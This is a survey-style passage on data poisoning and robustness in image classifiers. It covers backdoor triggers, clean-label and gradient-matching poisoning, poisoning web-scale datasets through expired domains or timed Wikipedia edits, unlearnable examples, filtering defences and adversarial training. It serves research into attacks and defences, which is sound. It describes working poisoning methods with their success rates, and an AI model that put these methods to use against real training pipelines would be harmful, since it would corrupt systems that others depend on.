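Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018), in *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, used a one-pixel trigger. They set the blue value to zero at one randomly chosen position in every training and validation image of one class, and kept the labels unchanged. At test time, they made the same change to images of a second class. The table shows how many of these altered test images each network misclassified, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

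| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, tampered | SVHN, clean | SVHN, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with three convolutional layers | 28.7% | 87.2% | 12.9% | 91.4% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 83.7% | 5.5% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 5.3% | 90.1% | 3.7% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 23.8% | 42.4% | 3.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-18 adapted to small images | 4.7% | 74.1% | 3.9% | 89.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.6% | 60.7% | 2.6% | 68.1% |

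The change affects only one of an image's 3,072 values, but the adversary has to make it in every image of a class, which is 10% of CIFAR-10. A network that relies on the altered pixel may also fail to recognise ordinary images of the first class, which lack it, and this could reveal the attack. The tampered validation images would hide the problem until the network was tested on untampered data. Alberti and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and say that a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) would easily remove the trigger. JPEG compression could remove it too, and random shifts and crops during training would probably weaken the attack.

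*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes a backdoor as a "shortcut" across the decision boundary. Ordinary images are already close to the boundary, but usually in a different direction for each image. A backdoor adds one small change that moves images from every other class into the target class. The detection method Neural Cleanse searches for this shortcut by calculating, for each class, the smallest pattern that pushes images from all other classes into it. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the method flags it as the likely target.

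*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that this amounts to searching for the smallest adversarial patch. The search works only if patches that fool a clean network are large, and the patches tested by Brown and colleagues did have to cover about 10% of the image to succeed reliably. It can miss a backdoor whose trigger is not a fixed pattern, such as a physical object or a particular kind of scene.

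### Replication under ordinary training conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced several attacks in conditions close to the originals, then changed one condition at a time. "Standard training" in the table means stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for convolutional networks, with normalised pixel values and randomly cropped and flipped images.

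| Attack | Original conditions | Standard training | ResNet-18 instead of the original network | Network unknown to the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 4% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 2% |

(The last figure for the clean-label backdoor matches the first because its original test already used a different network from the one on which the adversary prepared the poisons.)

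Feature collision's success rate also fell to 7% when Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the perturbations to 8 grey levels. Without that limit, some of its supposedly clean images were so distorted that nobody could recognise them. Flipping the target image from left to right also reduced success to 7%. This is a serious weakness, because an adversary who wants a network to overlook her car would need the attack to work from many angles. However, an attack that surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space improved from 88% to 100% when the frozen network had been trained on a different dataset.

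They then tested all the attacks under the same conditions. The networks were trained from random weights on CIFAR-10, with 500 of the 50,000 images altered by at most 8 grey levels. The three attacks in the table succeeded in less than 3% of trials, and gradient matching succeeded in 26%. Its success rate depended heavily on the architecture, falling from 45% on ResNet-18, for which the adversary had prepared the poisons, to 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11.

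Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark themselves and got success rates of 45%, 36% and 8%. When they prepared the poisons on six networks, two of each architecture, the rates were 49%, 38% and 35%. Gradient matching can also work despite random crops and flips if the adversary includes them in her calculations. In another of their tests, success fell from 100% to 32.5% when only the developer used them, but was 91.25% when the adversary also accounted for them.

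Tom Goldstein is an author of all three papers, so the replication was not simply criticism from rivals. Schwarzschild and colleagues call the earlier methods "valuable prototypes" and say that a paper introducing a new attack is useful even if its tests are narrow. They conclude that many of the methods are not a practical threat, but that some recent ones are cause for concern.

Newer experiments support that concern. In *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), gradient matching succeeded in 75% to 100% of 20 trials on ResNet-18, depending on whether the limit was 8, 16 or 22 grey levels. Four recent clean-label backdoors, each altering 1% of CIFAR-10, worked on 90% to 94% of test images with the trigger, even though the networks trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. The comparison with the older backdoors is loose because the triggers differ in size and visibility.

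### Which images are easy to poison

Attack success varies widely between targets, which an average rate doesn't show. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to make networks misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 plane images as each of the nine other classes. They trained eight networks for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded every time for 58.67% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%.

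Xu and colleagues suggest that the easy targets are close to the decision boundary, so the boundary's position relative to them changes during ordinary training. To test this, they trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each test image received the correct label during training. Attacks succeeded on 93.83% of attempts against the planes with the least consistent labels and 47.28% against those with the most consistent. The network's confidence at the end of training did not show which targets were easy. In one comparison, both groups had an average confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded on 46.8% of attempts in one and 90.5% in the other.

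The relationship was weak for a random sample of planes. It was also inconsistent on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, perhaps because the networks had too few training images per class.

Xu and colleagues also define a poisoning distance that resembles boundary distance but concerns the weights instead of the image:

poisoning distance = smallest η > 0 such that the network with weights w − η∇L(w; x_t, y_adv) assigns x_t to y_adv

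The poisoning distance measures how far the weights must move along one gradient. It is an estimate, since poisoned training may take a shorter path. For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the wrong class that was hardest to induce had a longer average poisoning distance than the one that was easiest to induce.

### Reaching web-scale datasets

An adversary can sometimes alter training images without access to a developer's computers. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that the list stays fixed while the images at those addresses can change. Someone who gains control of an address after the list is published, for instance because its domain has expired, can replace the image that developers later download.

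Another attack targets datasets built from publicly editable sites that are copied at predictable times. The adversary edits a page shortly before it is copied, so the edit can enter the dataset even if editors later remove it. Wikipedia's official snapshots are particularly exposed because the articles are copied in a documented order.

According to Han and colleagues, an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, by buying expired domains. That percentage is only a fifth of the smallest share of altered images that Geiping and colleagues reported for ImageNet, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that percentages do not carry over reliably between datasets of different sizes.

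Some datasets also have many small sources. Schwarzschild and colleagues examined the first 100 image search results for each CIFAR-10 class name and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, an adversary who altered 10% of one class would control 0.01% of the whole. An adversary could therefore realistically gain access to a web dataset, but access alone does not show that a particular attack would succeed.

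### Finding and removing poisoned images

In a test cited by Han and colleagues, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of clean-label poisons, which have altered pixels but correct labels. Their method, SAGE, starts from 22 images checked by an expert: two clean ones from each CIFAR-10 class and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on other photographs turns every image into a list of features. SAGE compares each training image with the 22 examples, giving more weight to the most similar ones, and removes the image if poisons make up at least half of the total weight.

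Against feature collision, gradient matching and a related attack, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. It removed less than 2% of the training set, and no attack then succeeded in more than 5% of trials. Another filter, EPIC, also limited gradient matching at 16 grey levels to a 5% success rate, but it removed about 20,000 images, compared with 900 for SAGE.

A defence may not need to find every poison. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE removed about half of the 250 poisons, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, though with 20 trials that is a difference of only four successes. Deep k-NN, which removes images whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours, found only about 39 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons at 16 grey levels, but the success rate still fell from 95% to 10%.

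The networks trained from random weights lost about five points of accuracy after cleaning. Having fewer training images is unlikely to explain this loss, because accuracy fell about as much when Deep k-NN removed only a few hundred images. Some other difference in training may have caused the loss, and it could also have contributed to the fall in attack success.

Backdoors were more persistent. SAGE reduced the success rates of the four recent attacks from 90–94% to 13–46%. A competing filter reduced them to 10% or less, but left networks with only 46–55% accuracy on ordinary images.

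SAGE also needs two confirmed poisons to start, so the developer must already have found examples of the attack. When Han and colleagues chose its clean examples without balancing the classes, the filter removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

*TraceGuard* (2026) filters collections of captioned images when the number of poisoned examples is unknown. Its premise is that poisons must act together to influence training, so it searches for patterns that groups of examples share. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations, but it can remove harmless images from a clean collection, and its results depend on the network that extracts the features. An adversary who knows how the filter works may also be able to evade it. Neither SAGE nor *TraceGuard* provides a certificate, which is a proof that a prediction cannot change unless the adversary alters more than a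 stated number of examples.

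## Small changes to every training image

An adversary who controls the whole training set can change every image by an amount too small to see and leave every label correct. A network trained on these images fits them almost perfectly but fails on unaltered test images. This is an availability attack. When the owners of the images make the changes to stop others from training on them, researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples.

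The attack has the same two levels as other poisoning, but the adversary wants errors on all test images rather than a chosen few:

maximise over δ₁, …, δₙ: average of L(w*; x, y) over unaltered test images

subject to: w* minimises the average of L(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over the training set, and ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every image i

### A gap between training and test images

Training on one set of images normally improves accuracy on another because both sets come from the same source. An availability attack alters the training images so that this no longer holds. Suppose the content of an image predicts its label 95% of the time, and the adversary adds to every training image a faint mark that always predicts the label. A network that relies on the mark makes no training errors, but it does no better than chance on test images, which have no mark. A developer who tested the network on some of the altered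 images would not notice the problem, because those images have the mark too.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) measures this gap with the Wasserstein distance at p = ∞, which caps the change to each image at ε. The paper analyses a variant of the earlier problem with thousands of weak features, in which the one strong feature is the class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

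With 3,072 weak features, each averaging η = 0.054 times the class as before, the best classifier is 99.9% accurate. An adversary with a budget of 2η can alter the training data so that each weak feature averages −η times the class instead. The best classifier for that data gives every weak feature a weight of the wrong sign, and is 0.6% accurate on unaltered data.

She could also shift the weak features the other way, which triples their averages and makes the training data easier to classify. The classifier then relies on them too much. Tao and colleagues prove that this also lowers accuracy, though always by less than the first shift. In their model the drop never exceeds about 3.5 percentage points, because the exaggerated features are still real evidence of the class. On photographs, noise that makes training easier does far more damage, because it can add patterns that unaltered photographs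 do not contain.

### Noise that raises the loss and noise that lowers it

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) addressed the two-level problem directly in *Learning to Confuse* by training a noise generator alongside a victim network. The victim took a training step on the noisy images, and they then adjusted the generator so that such a step would raise the victim's loss on clean images. The table shows the accuracy of newly trained networks on clean test images.

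| Dataset | Budget (l-infinity) | Trained on clean images | Trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28% | 28.77% |

The CIFAR-10 budget is about eight grey levels, but the MNIST budget is 77, enough to make the changes easy to see. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on MNIST, so a network with 0.25% accuracy must have learned something consistently wrong.

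Two simpler methods followed in 2021, and they push the training loss in opposite directions. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, lowered it with error-minimising noise:

minimise over w and δ₁, …, δₙ: average of L(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

One algorithm trains a network for a few steps, adds noise to the images by projected gradient descent to reduce the loss further, and repeats this until the network makes almost no errors. The noise is meant to leave a network nothing to learn, since an image with no loss produces no gradient. With each pixel changed by at most 8/255, training on the altered images reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.77% to 19.93%. Using the same noise for every image in a class reduced it to 16.42%.

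In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) raised the loss instead. They made error-maximising noise by running an ordinary evasion attack on the training images against a network already trained on the clean versions. Huang and colleagues had tried this with 20 gradient steps per image and found that new networks still learned well. With 250 steps and the same budget of 8/255, Fowl and colleagues reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25%. Accuracy was 40.14% with half the budget, and 90.52% with random noise of the full size.

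On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, raising the loss worked less well and left 36.63% accuracy. Pushing all the images of each class towards one particular wrong class left only 1.45%.

Non-robust features explain why this works. An image of a dog pushed towards "cat" contains faint cat patterns but keeps the label "dog", so the network learns to link those patterns to dogs and later labels real cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found that the poisoned networks confused the classes that the attack had paired. When the researchers relabelled the altered images with the classes that the attacked network had assigned to them, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

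The poisoned ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without the noise. Its decision boundary therefore runs between nearly every altered image and its original, although the two differ by at most eight grey levels per value.

Training on error-maximising noise teaches the network to associate real patterns with the wrong label, while error-minimising noise teaches it to associate new patterns with the right one. Either way, the network learns a rule about the noise that does not hold for unaltered images.

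### The noise as a shortcut

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, asked what these kinds of noise have in common. They gave each noise pattern the label of the image it came from and trained linear classifiers on the patterns alone. The classifiers fitted 100% of the noise from Feng and colleagues' method, 100% of the error-minimising noise and at least 91.5% of the error-maximising noise. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a linear classifier reached only 49.9%. The noise is therefore linearly separable by class, or nearly so, unlike the images. A deep network could fit the images too, but fitting the noise is a much simpler way to lower the loss.

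Yu and colleagues tested whether separable noise is enough by generating it without attacking any network. They drew random points in one cluster per class and turned them into faint image patterns. This noise worked about as well as the earlier kinds and took seconds to generate for ImageNet, while other methods took dozens of hours.

Separable noise is sufficient for a strong attack, but not necessary. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested autoregressive noise, in which each value depends on its neighbours by a rule that differs between classes. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of this noise, compared with 53.88% of clean images, yet the noise is a strong attack. Convolutional filters process small neighbourhoods of pixels, so they are well suited to detecting such rules.

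Networks trained on altered images can also learn more than the shortcut. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained only the last layer of such networks on 5,000 clean images. A network first trained on error-maximising noise then reached 69.99% accuracy, compared with 35.97% for one whose other layers had random weights. A network first trained on images with one error-minimising pattern per class reached only 34.09%, so it had learned little of use. Low test accuracy therefore does not prove that a network has learned nothing from someone's pictures.

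The shortcut can also make the attack detectable. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes fitting a very simple network to a suspect dataset. A linear network fits less than half of clean CIFAR-10, so a near-perfect fit suggests that the data has been altered.

### Making the noise with a linear classifier

If deep networks fail because they learn a linear shortcut, an adversary should be able to build the noise with a linear classifier alone. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, a paper from January 2026, tried this. They trained a linear classifier v on the clean images, then kept it fixed and solved, for each image,

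minimise over δ: 0.9 × (cross-entropy of v(δ) with the label y) + 0.1 × (distance of v(x − δ) from equal probabilities)

subject to: ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The altered image is x − δ, and subtracting the pattern δ marks the class as well as adding it would. The term weighted 0.9 makes the pattern alone reveal the class, and the other makes the altered image as uninformative as possible to the linear classifier.

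A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images had a test accuracy of 12.77%, compared with 92.11% after training on clean ones. Four other convolutional networks had accuracies between 14% and 21%. On 100 ImageNet classes, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 66.00% to 2.26%. The noise for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds to compute, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 11 hours for Fowl and colleagues' noise.

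To check what the network had learned, Liu and colleagues also moved the noise from one image to another chosen at random. On test images, the network's prediction matched the class of the noise rather than that of the picture 96.36% of the time, which is direct evidence for the shortcut account.

They also suggest that unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. They measured linearity by how much a one-step gradient attack lowered accuracy. When half the training images carried the noise, an attack of one grey level lowered accuracy by 44.4 points, compared with 28.0 points for a network trained on clean images alone. Seven other kinds of noise had a similar effect.

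This measure is weak, though, because a one-step attack also does more damage when the boundary is closer. Comparing one-step and many-step attacks, as in the earlier argument against linearity, would separate the two explanations. The experiment does show that making effective noise requires neither a deep network nor any knowledge of convolution.

### Adding clean images

All the results so far depend on altering the whole training set, and a modest number of clean images can undo the attack. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on the full set reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% for one trained on only the clean 20%.

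Liu and colleagues explain this with the gradients of the loss. They found that the average gradient of the clean images is almost at right angles to that of the altered ones. If a share r of the training images is altered, a training step of size α then changes the loss on the clean images by approximately

−α(1 − r)‖∇L_clean‖²

The altered images reduce the clean images' contribution to each training step but do not counteract it. Gradient matching succeeds with far fewer poisoned images because it aligns their gradients with the adversary's gradient.

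A larger comparison may not show that networks learn from altered images, because its baseline network was probably trained poorly on the small clean set. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2024) applied eight kinds of noise to 80% of CIFAR-10 and reported accuracies of 85.70% to 88.11%, compared with 77.36% from the clean 20% alone. But Fowl and colleagues reached 87.90% with the same share of clean images.

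*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) describes noise that brings the accuracy of a network trained on both altered and clean images closer to that of one trained on the clean images alone. This makes the altered images less useful to whoever collects them, but a network can still learn from the clean ones.

### Compression, augmentation and adversarial training

A developer with no clean images can try to destroy the noise or train in a way that ignores it. Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with every training image altered. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered test images. In self-supervised training, the network learns features from the images without using their labels, and a classifier is added afterwards.

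| Noise | Ordinary training | Greyscale and strong JPEG compression | Adversarial training, 4/255 | Self-supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86% | 82.40% | 89.57% | 90.55% |
| Error-minimising | 32.53% | 82.12% | 89.31% | 88.45% |
| Error-maximising | 12.45% | 81.10% | 85.67% | 75.77% |
| Robust error-minimising | 18.91% | 80.04% | 34.45% | 86.70% |
| Autoregressive | 10.95% | 82.83% | 72.94% | 86.86% |
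| Imperfect restoration | 10.39% | 29.42% | 32.21% | 43.24% |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which contains most of the noise. At the strongest setting, it restores accuracy almost to the level of compressed clean images for every kind of noise in the table except the last. The noise that Liu and colleagues made with a linear classifier takes stronger compression to remove than most. Accuracy was 35.26% after light compression and 76.71% after the strongest.

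Tao and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why adversarial training works. Every original image lies within ε of its altered version, so a network that is correct everywhere within ε of the altered images must also be correct on the originals. In their example with thousands of weak features, the best robust linear classifier ignores them and recovers 84% accuracy from the one strong feature. In practice, adversarial training at 4/255 reached 83.36% accuracy on Liu and colleagues' noise, three points less than on clean images.

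*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) countered this defence with noise that lowers the loss of adversarial training, which adds a third level to the optimisation. The table shows that the noise works at 4/255, although compression defeats it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that changing the settings of adversarial training also lets a network learn from these images. The noise also seems less able to act as a shortcut on its own. When Liu and colleagues moved it to other images, the network classified them by the noise only about 18% of the time.

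Imperfect restoration, introduced by Huang, Styborski and colleagues, does much better against all the countermeasures in the table. It blurs all the images of a class with one random filter, then applies a second filter that partly reverses the blur. The remaining distortion identifies the class and covers the whole picture, so cropping and compression do not remove it. But the method does not cap the change to each pixel, so the original image may lie outside the region that adversarial training covers, and the comparison with capped noise is not quite fair.

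Heavier augmentation (random changes to the images during training) is another option, not shown in the table. The existing method UEraser transforms each image in several random ways and, early in training, uses only the version with the highest loss. If a transformation destroys the shortcut, the loss goes up, so the network trains mainly on versions where the shortcut no longer works. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tested UEraser against six kinds of noise and recovered between 83.88% and 90.21% accuracy.

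Their own method uses gradients to learn which transformations to apply. It recovered 80.0% on error-minimising noise, which they had tuned it for, but only 22.10% on autoregressive noise. A countermeasure fitted to one shortcut may therefore fail against another. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) likewise found that image transformations and adversarial training both defeat an older attack designed to work on networks the attacker does not know.

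### Pretrained networks

Most of these experiments train networks from random weights, but many developers start from a network that has already learned from other photographs. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a developer freezes some of that network's layers, keeping their weights fixed during training. With the first two of a ResNet-18's four blocks frozen, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 18.47% to 64.93% for error-minimising noise and from 13.91% to 79.27% for autoregressive noise. Training on clean images gave 90.54%. Freezing the last two blocks instead left autoregressive noise almost fully effective, with accuracy at 12.41%.

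Their explanation is that the early layers have learned to respond to patterns in natural photographs and pass on little of the noise. If those layers are frozen, training cannot adapt them to the shortcut. Designing the noise for a particular pretrained network helped, but the benefit transferred poorly to networks with other pretrained weights. Wang, Ni and colleagues therefore designed noise that resembles real image features in the early layers, and report that it remains effective when those layers are frozen.

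### Sabotage and protection

Tao and colleagues treat the attack as sabotage by an outsider. A company that collects training images from strangers cannot detect it by checking labels, because all the labels are correct. If every image is altered, discarding the suspicious ones leaves nothing to train on. Huang and colleagues use the same mathematics to protect people who post photographs of themselves, and *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) surveys this use along with other protective uses of adversarial noise. In papers on protection, the person who adds the noise is the "defender" instead of the attacker, and adversarial training counts as an attack.

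Some uses are harder to classify. Feng and colleagues suggest that an organisation could release data for peer assessment while preventing the recipients from building a good classifier with it. Fowl and colleagues point out that a social media company could alter its users' pictures both to protect their privacy and to keep a commercial advantage.

Clean images in the training set are less of a problem for people protecting their own photographs than for a saboteur who wants to ruin the whole network. Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people in a face recognition training set that also contained 10,525 other people. The trained network recognised the 50 in only 16% of new, unaltered photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues lowered the 16% to 8%. However, a system that compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person still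 worked well on the 50, because it had learned from everyone else's pictures how to compare faces.

A saboteur can exploit this too. When Huang and colleagues altered only the bird images in CIFAR-10, adding the same pattern to each, the network misclassified almost every unaltered bird but did about as well as before on the other classes. An adversary who altered all the positive images used to train a tumour detector could try to cause false negatives in the same way, since the network might learn to rely on noise that new patients' scans lack.

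The protective noise also has to keep working after ordinary handling of the pictures. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) points out that the original error-minimising noise is tuned to one fixed resolution, and a later method made for faces cannot protect people absent from its training set. Developers can still train on clean photographs that a person posted before using the noise. As Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note, nobody can change a picture after others have downloaded it, so noise added today has to withstand every countermeasure developers invent later.

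## How well defences work and what they cost

Adversarial training is the best-established defence against altered test images. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that most alternatives, such as denoising or randomising the input, later failed against attacks adapted to them.

### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training chooses weights that make the loss small on the images as they are. Adversarial training chooses weights that make it small on the worst version of each image within a budget:

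minimise over w: average over the training images of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y)]

The inner maximisation is a fixed-budget attack and the outer minimisation is training, and in practice the two alternate. The settings below come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), whose best network is among the most robust for CIFAR-10.

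1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with the current weights, using ten steps of projected gradient descent. The l-infinity budget is 8/255 and each step is 2/255.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and calculate how each weight affects the loss on the perturbed images.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, discard the perturbations and start on the next batch.

Step 3 can ignore that new weights slightly change which perturbation maximises the loss. At a maximum, a small shift in δ hardly changes the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. The method is approximate because ten gradient steps may not reach the true maximum. It is also slow, since the attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

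The connection with boundary distance is exact for a linear classifier. An adversary with budget ε can lower the score on the correct side by ε‖w‖_q and no more, so adversarial training applies its loss to

y·g(x) − ε‖w‖_q

where y is +1 or −1. This quantity is above zero exactly when the image is on the correct side and more than ε from the boundary.

In the earlier example, the two classes are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The classifiers g(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + 10x₂ agree on the score of each image, so they have the same loss in ordinary training. But the second has a tilted boundary only about 0.1 from the images. If an attack can move an image by an l2 distance of up to 0.5, the worst-case score, counted as positive when the classification is correct, is 0.5 for the first classifier and 1 − 0.5√101, or about −4, for the second. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss, so it rules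 out the tilted boundary.

Deep networks show a similar effect, since adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther away in the measurements by Paiton and colleagues.

The images nearest the boundary contribute little to robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and singled out the images that the network misclassified after a perturbation of only a tenth of the budget. Training with weaker perturbations on those images, or none, hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitably weak perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust.

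Wang, Ye and colleagues infer that full-strength perturbations of the images nearest the boundary only complicate it, which harms accuracy on new images. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training made the boundary flatter near test images, so any added complexity probably lies farther from those images.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable, because an attacker can easily reverse some of the useful evidence. In the artificial problem with thousands of weak features, a classifier that ignores those features to resist attack is only 70% accurate, compared with 99.9% for one that uses them.

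Papers on defences usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, which hides this drawback. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with undefended ones. The last column of the table includes only networks with a published accuracy for an undefended version of exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the best undefended model | Gap to the same architecture |
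|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 points | 8.52 points |

Some of the best undefended models were trained on huge external photo collections, so the last column better isolates the effect of adversarial training. For some datasets, that column is based on few networks, only nine for CIFAR-10 in l2 and ten for CIFAR-100.

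The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best undefended model has 99.5% clean accuracy, so the robust network makes about 13 times as many errors on unaltered images. Its clean accuracy is only about one point below that of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a common convolutional network that RobustBench lists at 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. But this second comparison understates how much clean accuracy the defence loses, because the robust network is much larger and its training included 300 million synthetic images.

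Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, minimises the sum of two terms, the loss on the unaltered image and β times the amount by which an attack changes the network's output. Raising β usually improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. However, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues found that raising β from 2 to 6 lowered both for a vision transformer, with clean accuracy falling from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%.

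### The most robust networks

The figure of 75.28% is too high. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, which for this network is 73.10%. The network is the one trained by Bartoldson and colleagues plus an operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's features. Without MeanSparse, it has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse therefore seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1.6 points, but under the stronger attack robust accuracy is 0.6 points lower with it than without it. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench gives 44.78% with MeanSparse under AutoAttack, 42.25% with MeanSparse under the stronger attack, and 42.66% for the original network.

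Robust accuracy has risen considerably since the early defences. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%. Much of the later gain came from training on synthetic images made by diffusion models. A WideResNet-70-16 from 2020, trained without extra images, reaches 57.14%, and one from 2023, trained with 50 million added synthetic images, reaches 70.69%, though other details of the training also changed.

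Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the data more directly. A vision transformer trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack. When synthetic images made up 90% of the training mix, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. A larger transformer, trained for longer, reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. Both figures are higher than those of the convolutional network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. However, RobustBench does not list the transformer, and an attack adapted to it might lower its robust accuracy, as happened with MeanSparse.

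All these accuracies are for attacks with a separate limit on how much each image can be changed. They fall much further when the adversary can divide a total amount of change among the images in the test set.

### Why many defences failed under stronger tests

Some published defences turned out to offer almost no protection. Four near the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list have clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. The attacks first used to test them presumably failed to find inputs that the networks misclassify.

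A search often fails because the defence disrupts the gradient without moving the boundary. If a defence makes random choices, a gradient calculated during one run may point in a poor direction for the next. If it solves an optimisation problem for every image, the gradient of the whole process may be hard to calculate. Misclassified images can still lie close to the original. For this reason, RobustBench generally excludes both kinds of defence unless they come with a proof of robustness.

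A network without any unusual component can also appear robust if it has learned to resist only one-step attacks, which developers use in training to save time. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, while it continued to resist the one-step attack.

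In a second run with more frequent measurements, accuracy against the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The one-step attack's direction had become unrelated to the one the stronger attack found. Even a three-step attack with small steps gave a misleading robust accuracy, which rose to 86%.

Pan also explains why further training did not repair the damage. Along a straight line from the averaged weights, which were still robust, to the collapsed ones, the network lost about 70% of its robustness, but the training loss varied by at most 7.5%. Minimizing the loss therefore did almost nothing to move the weights back. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy on held-out images under a ten-step attack drops. Combined with an improved one-step method, this gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and none of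 the runs collapsed.

A standard test avoids badly chosen attacks, but it cannot cover every new defence. The designer of an adaptive attack studies the defence and changes the loss or the search to suit it. RobustBench lists one network's accuracy as 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% under a further attack, and another's as 18.50% and 7.40%. Automatic warnings can help show where an adaptive attack is needed. Talluri reports that a check on whether the attack had converged caught 11 of 12 known cases of misleading gradients, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

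### A forecast that robustness levels off near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They trained convolutional networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

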